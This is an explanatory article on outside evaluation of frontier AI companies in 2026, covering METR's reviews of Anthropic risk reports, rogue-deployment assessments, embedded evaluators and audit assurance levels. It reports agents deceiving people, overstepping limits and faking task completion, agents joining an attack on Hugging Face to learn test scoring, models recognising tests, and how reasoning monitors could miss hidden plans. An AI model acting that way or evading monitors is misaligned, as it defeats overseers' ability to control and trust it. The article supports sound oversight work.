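METR's next review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

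In March, METR had written that all five changed their answers after the follow-up. For the new review, it received the survey questions and a summary of the follow-ups, and learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's first review had not caught this small error. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives a more accurate summary: 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one didn't directly answer.

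The survey had larger problems. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have picked the same option as someone who thought it was zero. The survey began by telling employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and it labelled the key table as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, because the chance of missing them all would be 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. A larger sample would not help much if employees are poor judges of what AI can do in their own work, as METR's earlier research on programmers had led it to suspect.

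METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research before that point. Progress could accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction.

In its summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research. The evidence from public use wasn't yet available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model in February, and METR's review came out on 8 May.

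METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and add the missing word "modest". Neither change would fix the survey, but the next one would benefit from METR's recommendations to use a larger sample and neutral wording, and to let respondents answer with any percentage.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR reviewed two sections of the report and had very different access for each.

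Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't redact anything. The company's feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter METR's conclusions.

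In that section, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing about it. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised this problem in both of its earlier sabotage reviews. A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether Anthropic gives the problem enough weight, but can't find out how often it occurs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's response to the risk report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

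METR had much more information for its review of the section on automated research. It reviewed the section as part of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work, for which the company provided a private version of the report, extensive internal data and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

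The wider investigation's findings were close to what METR had described in May. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of a general capability index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, saying that from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

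The public can check little of this. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By the materiality criterion, these redactions were far more serious than any in the earlier reports.

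In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, and it applies even if Anthropic has no interest in protecting itself from criticism. The redactions also have a serious drawback, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This is the "evidence-laundering" that Shlegeris described, made harder by the ambiguity of the hidden evidence.

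### SecureBio and the weapons chapter

METR's May review of the February report did not cover its two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate how soon AI might automate research in such fields. For the August report, Anthropic engaged SecureBio to review the chapter on these weapons. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside access, which is for narrow reviews, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

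A specialist can test assumptions that a general reviewer has to accept. In the February report, for example, Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of what would happen in other sciences. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. Biologists could judge whether AI is likely to become dangerous in their field first. They could also ask whether the experts who rated Mythos 5.1's help worked on the right problems and had enough time to find its strengths.

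SecureBio would be reviewing its own work when it assessed the tests it helped to build, so its view of the rest of the argument would be more informative. It also needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### Can a reviewer get beyond the developer's evidence?

The main objection to these reviews is that the developer chooses which claims to make and supplies most of the evidence for them. Reviewers can respond by demanding assurances, asking follow-up questions and pointing out missing claims. This has worked to some extent for METR. Its questions led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure, and its review of the February report revealed the miscounted survey answer. METR also challenged omissions, such as the effect of partial automation. For Opus 4.6, it wanted Anthropic to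 state that its conclusion held only if no other major AI developer, whose safeguards might be weaker, was using Claude at scale.

These questions stay mostly within the subjects the developer has chosen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber attacks out of its core threats. A reviewer engaged for one section has little opportunity to assess threats that have no section. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't.

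METR also couldn't check some of the evidence. In the pilot, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much Anthropic had scaled up training. In its review of the survey, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The original messages and more interviews with employees chosen by METR would help.

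A developer's assurances can also be truthful but wrong. Several items on METR's checklist concern what the developer knows, such as whether there are "no known reasons" to think that test results are misleading. The fourth of Anthropic's cyber incidents, which the company overlooked from January to August 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic couldn't have told METR about the incident when METR started reviewing that model's sabotage report in February, because the company hadn't noticed it yet.

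The incident came to light only when Anthropic was collecting records for METR. A reviewer assessing what a model has done should therefore ask for the underlying records as well as the developer's assurance, and check a sample of the records itself.

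## Company-wide assessments and evaluators who work inside the company

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released by early November. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research. If outsiders only tested models shortly before release, they would not yet have tested these three.

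An unreleased model can still cause harm. Developers use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to write code and run experiments. The damage a misbehaving agent could do depends on which systems it can reach, how well the company monitors it, whether anyone reads the alerts, and who can shut it down. Two companies could therefore run the same model at very different levels of risk. The model's test scores wouldn't show the difference, so an evaluator has to assess the whole company to see it.

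Evaluators also don't have to wait for a launch to do a company-wide assessment. They can repeat it every few months, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as much more promising for judging misalignment risk than studying one model when it becomes public. But the results go out of date. METR's first company-wide assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March and came out on 19 May, by which time the companies may well have been using newer models.

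### The Frontier Risk Report

For that first assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote one public report on all four companies. They received a draft a week before publication as notice only, though METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

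The companies therefore approved which facts METR could publish, but not the text itself. A company could withhold an embarrassing number, but it couldn't rewrite the conclusion METR had drawn from it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit whole evaluation reports for approval.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. On work that is easy to check, such as recreating an existing program or finding security holes, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need to last for long.

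METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from real misbehaviour, because it gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. It collected publicly reported incidents, incidents that the companies disclosed privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A test before release couldn't have supplied the privately disclosed incidents, because they happened while the companies' own staff were using the models.

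On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitoring system that reads this reasoning has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many harmful actions. METR staff also spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and later, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

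METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. The second finding is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the danger. That limit was temporary, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also rests partly on what the companies told METR about their own monitoring.

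### What METR left out

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether another company started and left. A company could have withdrawn because it disliked its private report, so the option to leave could make the industry look safer than it is.

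The companies could also have private information about them removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned these removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. The removals probably did little harm to the conclusions, but readers saw less of the supporting evidence than METR did.

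METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't essential to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. An editor might have cut such claims anyway, but the lack of comparisons is a larger loss, because someone deciding which company to regulate more strictly, or to work for, would want to know whose monitoring was worst.

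METR probably could not have obtained all four companies' cooperation on stricter terms. Unless a law requires participation, a company that expects to rank last can decline. A reader who commented on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which seems right for the pilot. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

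### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In November it published the narrower study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to a little over half a year of one person's work, which isn't much for a study of a large AI company.

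METR could examine Anthropic's internal scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. But, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or the unreleased models. In the spring, METR had been able to test internal models itself. In the autumn, it relied more on data Anthropic had produced, though it had much more of that data.

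METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4, just below the original interval. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for this: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

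METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it had much less evidence for the split between AI and the remaining causes.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because individual gains don't carry over to the whole company. A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a fraction f of the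 work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total work goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12).

When f is one half, the result is about 1.8, so researchers could be right about a twelvefold gain on half of their work while the company moved less than twice as fast. METR avoided giving employees' estimates too much weight, which an evaluator who spent months among enthusiastic employees could easily do.

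The terms of publication had changed since the spring. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR now had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed how much Anthropic had removed and, according to Infobae, acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Greater access had let METR learn more of what Anthropic knew, including more that it could not show the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, which may let readers make at least a partial comparison.

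### The September pledges and METR's proposal

The 11-week assessment was temporary, and McCandlish described it as separate from Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the plan on 12 September in an essay calling for slower AI development. He presented embedded evaluators as the first step and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

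OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". It said that developers and assessors should settle scope and access before testing begins and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These principles do not specify how much an evaluator would see or how long it would stay. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the later October negotiations over editorial control. It names an embedded evaluator at Anthropic but none at OpenAI.

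On 18 September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, an Accenture business, as its evaluator. Anthropic would pay Faculty, although it said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

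An evaluator who follows a decision as it happens can learn things that a later reviewer can't. A risk report gives the argument the company settled on, but it may leave out that one team wanted to delay the release, or that staff dropped a test because it kept producing alarming results. An embedded evaluator might hear about either, if staff still speak openly in front of them.

METR set out its own terms on 14 October in a proposal for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. METR divides the analysis into three parts:

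- *Alignment.* The evaluator studies a developer's internal incidents and asks whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
- *Control.* The evaluator asks whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- *Acceleration of AI research.* The evaluator estimates how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Reuters adds that METR wants developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and wants assessments to disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews address an obvious weakness of METR's 2025 review, which included only one private interview. Timely publication matters because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has replaced it.

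### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. It described a three-tier system.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
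| Second | More information than in the first tier | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, apart from three closed categories | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

Faculty isn't in the table because Anthropic's announcement left Faculty's tier unclear. In September, Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator and defined the role by access comparable to an employee's. A month later, METR was the only evaluator with that access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited rights. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "embedded" alone how much an evaluator can see.

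In the third tier, Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are clearly better than the spring pilot's, under which many removals went unmarked, though a category can still cover a great deal. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the October review of Anthropic's misalignment section under older terms and expected future engagements to have different ones.

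Customer data, material protected by legal privilege, and the architecture of the models stay closed. The architecture could be important. In the spring, METR used information about it to establish that the four companies' best models couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally, a monitor that reads the written part could miss a harmful plan. An evaluator who didn't know about the change might go on trusting the monitor.

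Anthropic closes this category because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they matter to an assessment. The speed of that approval is therefore important. As a simple safeguard, Anthropic could confirm in writing, for each new model, whether the model can still do long reasoning only by writing it out. This would tell METR what it needs to know without revealing the design.

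Legal privilege could cause similar trouble after an accident. If a company's lawyers direct the internal investigation, the most detailed account of what went wrong may be privileged. The underlying logs usually wouldn't be, so an agreement could guarantee access to them.

### Keeping secrets

Developers that let evaluators in have reason to worry about leaks. METR has worked with several competing companies, so an attacker who got into its systems might learn about more than one of them. METR (2026) assigns sensitive information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to a small group inside METR. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders. In March, someone stole an access key for public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed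 by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, the rest of METR can't see the six-person team's material, and Clubic reports that this includes researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The restriction limits leaks, but it also keeps the evidence from the colleagues best able to challenge the team's reasoning.

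The Indian Express describes two further measures that developers and evaluators were discussing in October. The first would have the developer's employees observe the embedded team at work. This could defeat the purpose of private interviews, because a worried employee is unlikely to speak up if a colleague is watching. The second would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is less damaging, but an evaluator who has seen only one company may mistake its habits for normal practice. The evaluator's organisation could send different people to different companies and let them compare general lessons about method without sharing secrets.

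### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so the examiners work on site and try to spot dangers before they affect the public. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect.

The largest difference is in power. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose a friendlier one or end the inspection. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR may publish its findings, whereas bank regulators usually keep an examiner's findings about a particular bank confidential. But an examiner can rely on a regulator to act on a private warning. METR has to persuade the public or the company, so heavy redaction would weaken its position much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner's.

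The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners, and he expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

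How much this matters depends on what the six are looking for. Suppose, for illustration, that they can read a random 2% of the company's internal records. They would have a 2% chance of finding a problem that left a trace in only one record, and about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding one that left traces in 100. A small team can therefore detect widespread bad habits, such as ignored alerts, but will probably miss a single serious event unless someone points it out. For rare events, private conversations with employees are likely to be more productive than extra reading, because anyone who knows about the event can direct the evaluators to the right record.

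### Investigating incidents

An outside investigation of a known incident is narrower, because there is a particular event to explain. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published guidance on such investigations. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need, and how they should share the results.

METR and Redwood Research then investigated the attack itself. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The Indian Express reports that they noticed gaps in the records and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But if they had kept to two days, they would have had to draw conclusions from incomplete data, possibly without knowing how much was missing.

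The report came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR's *Featured Research* fairly describes the investigation as a partnership. OpenAI held the evidence, and the investigators depended on it for the transcripts. OpenAI also redacted non-public information and gave feedback that led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

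A change of emphasis can still affect what readers conclude, even if every finding stays in. METR and Redwood also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their concern was understandable, because a harsh report on the first company to cooperate could discourage others from doing the same, but it also gave OpenAI some protection without the company having to ask for it.

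Publishing the draft from before the developer commented, with only the confidential passages removed, would reduce this problem. METR had already published two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Investigators also need a way to check that the transcripts are complete. They could ask for a list of all runs in the relevant period, compare it with separate records such as computing bills or network logs, and ask about any mismatch before interpreting what the agents did.

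METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's cyber incidents. Its list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on them, and the assessment of Anthropic's research speed was a separate project. METR runs agents in its own tests too, and has checked those tests for the same problem. At the end of August, it said an initial scan had found no evidence that an agent had hacked a third party, and it promised a more detailed update.

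### When evaluators come to share the company's view

The main danger of closer access is capture, in which evaluators gradually adopt the company's view of its risks. This can happen without bribes or threats. People who share an office with a safety team for months learn its vocabulary, get to like its members and hear its reasons for taking shortcuts. Many of those reasons will be good, and hearing them is part of why the evaluators are there. But it can be hard for evaluators to tell whether they are less worried because they know more or because they have got used to the risk.

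The assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how much evaluators can depend on the people they are assessing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. It is a good sign that METR changed its mind in response to new evidence, but most of that evidence came from Anthropic's data and staff, and a different set of interviews might have led to a different conclusion.

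Capture is easily confused with dependence, where an evaluator keeps an independent opinion but softens it to avoid losing access. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's restraint in the spring and the drafting of the Hugging Face report are both evidence of dependence. Neither involved evaluators who worked permanently inside a developer, so keeping evaluators outside the company clearly doesn't prevent it. An embedded team may even be in a stronger position if its agreement guarantees access that others have to renegotiate for every project, though it also has more to lose.

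METR's record so far doesn't suggest that it has been captured. It disclosed the heavy redactions and openly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. But both examples come from projects outside the embedded arrangement, and by 5 November METR's list of publications included nothing from the embedded team of six. The team's first report should at least show how it works under these conditions, since METR has promised to openly describe the team's scope, access and other limitations.

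Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions limit dependence but do little about the familiarity that comes from working inside the company. Replacing evaluators after a fixed period would help more, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. Evaluators could also write down what would worry them before they arrive, and explain in the final report any standard they later relaxed. This would take very little effort and would reveal some of the drift in judgement that a long stay can cause.

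A second evaluator who hasn't worked alongside the company's staff could examine part of the same evidence. The information barrier around METR's team makes this difficult now, but Anthropic could give one or two senior outsiders access under the same confidentiality rules. If they reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, readers would have reason to suspect capture, although the outsiders might also have misunderstood something METR's six evaluators had learned.

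Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk is still immature and companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The risk of capture strengthens her argument, because public evidence lets outside researchers notice when an evaluator has become too lenient. If the evidence stays inside the company, the people best placed to notice are those who have been there as long as the evaluator and may have become lenient themselves.

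## Audits against a standard and levels of assurance

People who want audits of AI developers partly agree with Ajeya Cotra that the field isn't ready for them. In their January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues accept that audits as they define them don't exist yet and describe what such audits would require. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an auditor.

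### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a process in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks are necessary because a developer could honestly describe weak safeguards.

The audit would cover four categories of risk:

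- intentional misuse, such as a user's attempt to build a biological weapon
- unintended system behaviour, from the accidental deletion of important files to a model that resists human control
- information security, including the theft of model weights
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

The last category is the least usual. Companies' own policies cover it only in part, and the California and New York laws that Brundage and colleagues examined leave it out. They compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list missed only incidents that didn't involve frontier AI or hadn't caused very significant harm. This comparison is a reasonable check against past harms, but it can't show whether the list covers new ones. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on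 AI.

This scope is one of eight design principles. The other seven are that auditors should examine the whole company, state how confident they are, have deep but secure access, keep their conclusions current, be independent and expert, use repeatable methods, and report clearly. If a developer refuses access without good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Shlegeris described a dilemma in which a reviewer has to either guess or assume the worst, and Brundage and colleagues favor the second option.

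### Why the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor might examine the public flagship model while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for example when a user splits a harmful task across several innocent-looking chats. And if the public product is secure but the servers that store the weights aren't, a thief can run the model without any of its safeguards.

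In the cyber incidents of 2026, for example, models reached real organisations from test environments. An audit of the models that Irregular's customers sold to the public could easily have left out those environments.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware matters because even training a model in secret takes a lot of chips. If a company can't account for its computing power, it either doesn't fully understand its own activities or is hiding some of them.

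### The four levels

The AI Assurance Levels grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 are a separate scale that grades only access.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion can cover | Rough cost |
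|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | One system, for a short time | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The systems and practices examined | $1 million or more |
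| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including weights and training data; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The whole company, while monitoring continues | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The whole company, even if it tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

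The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors mainly catch mistakes and carelessness, and a company that tried to deceive them would have a good chance of succeeding. AAL-2 is still much stronger than AAL-1 because the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning some of the company's own tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers get.

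An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 conclusion when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for such a person and borrowed its standard of proof from arms control. They suggest it could be used, for example, to check whether the US and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

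They placed the best practice of the time at AAL-1 and counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at that level, though they admitted that some other industries wouldn't call such work an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the methods for AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026.

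Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons. First, the auditor has to know at these levels that nothing important is missing, and even tiny omissions can matter. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Second, the evidence that would rule this out is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Third, the auditor has to keep collecting that evidence, because a company can change its systems after passing an audit. If serious investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were unsure about both dates.

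### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims, "Our biological misuse filter runs on all customer traffic." The filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for each level of assurance suggest how an auditor would check this claim, though they don't discuss it themselves.

An AAL-1 auditor would read a description of the filter, get a written statement from the company that it covers all traffic, and interview the person in charge. The auditor would then send the model dangerous biological requests with the filter on and again with it off. Both runs are needed because the model may refuse such requests even without the filter. If the filter blocks requests that the model would otherwise answer, the auditor can say that it worked on the tested system during the weeks of the audit, but would have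 only the company's statement that it covers all traffic.

At AAL-2, the auditor would ask for a list of every way customers reach the model, such as the chat app, the API and other companies' cloud services, along with any customers who have an exemption. It would then sample requests from the logs and check whether each has a filter record. If it sampled 3,000 at random and all of them had one, it could say with 95% confidence that the filter had read at least 99.9% of the logged traffic.

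The remaining 0.1% could be the traffic that matters. If one exempt customer sends 0.02% of requests, there is a 55% chance (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰) that a random sample of 3,000 includes none of them. The auditor should therefore sample each route and each type of contract separately. It should also find out who approves exemptions, and whether requests wait or go through unfiltered when the filter crashes. It would still have to trust that the list of routes is complete and that the logs are genuine.

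An AAL-3 auditor could test both of those assumptions. It would have permanent access to the systems that direct traffic and would get an automatic alert whenever the company added a route. It could also compare the filter's records with the computing power used for customers' requests. If the chips did much more work than the filtered requests required, some traffic probably bypassed the filter. After a year, the auditor might report that the filter had covered all traffic except during two outages, and say how long each lasted.

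At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that the company might be faking the records, perhaps to hide unfiltered servers it runs for a favoured customer. Independent teams would visit data centres without warning and use hardware that cryptographically proves which software it is running. They would destroy a few chips to look for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company had not declared.

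A high assurance level means little if the company has chosen an undemanding claim. A filter claimed only to run on every request would pass at all four levels even if it missed half of the dangerous ones. An auditor would learn more about how well it blocks dangerous requests from the simple tests at AAL-1 than from years of records showing that it always ran.

### Where the arrangements of late 2026 fit

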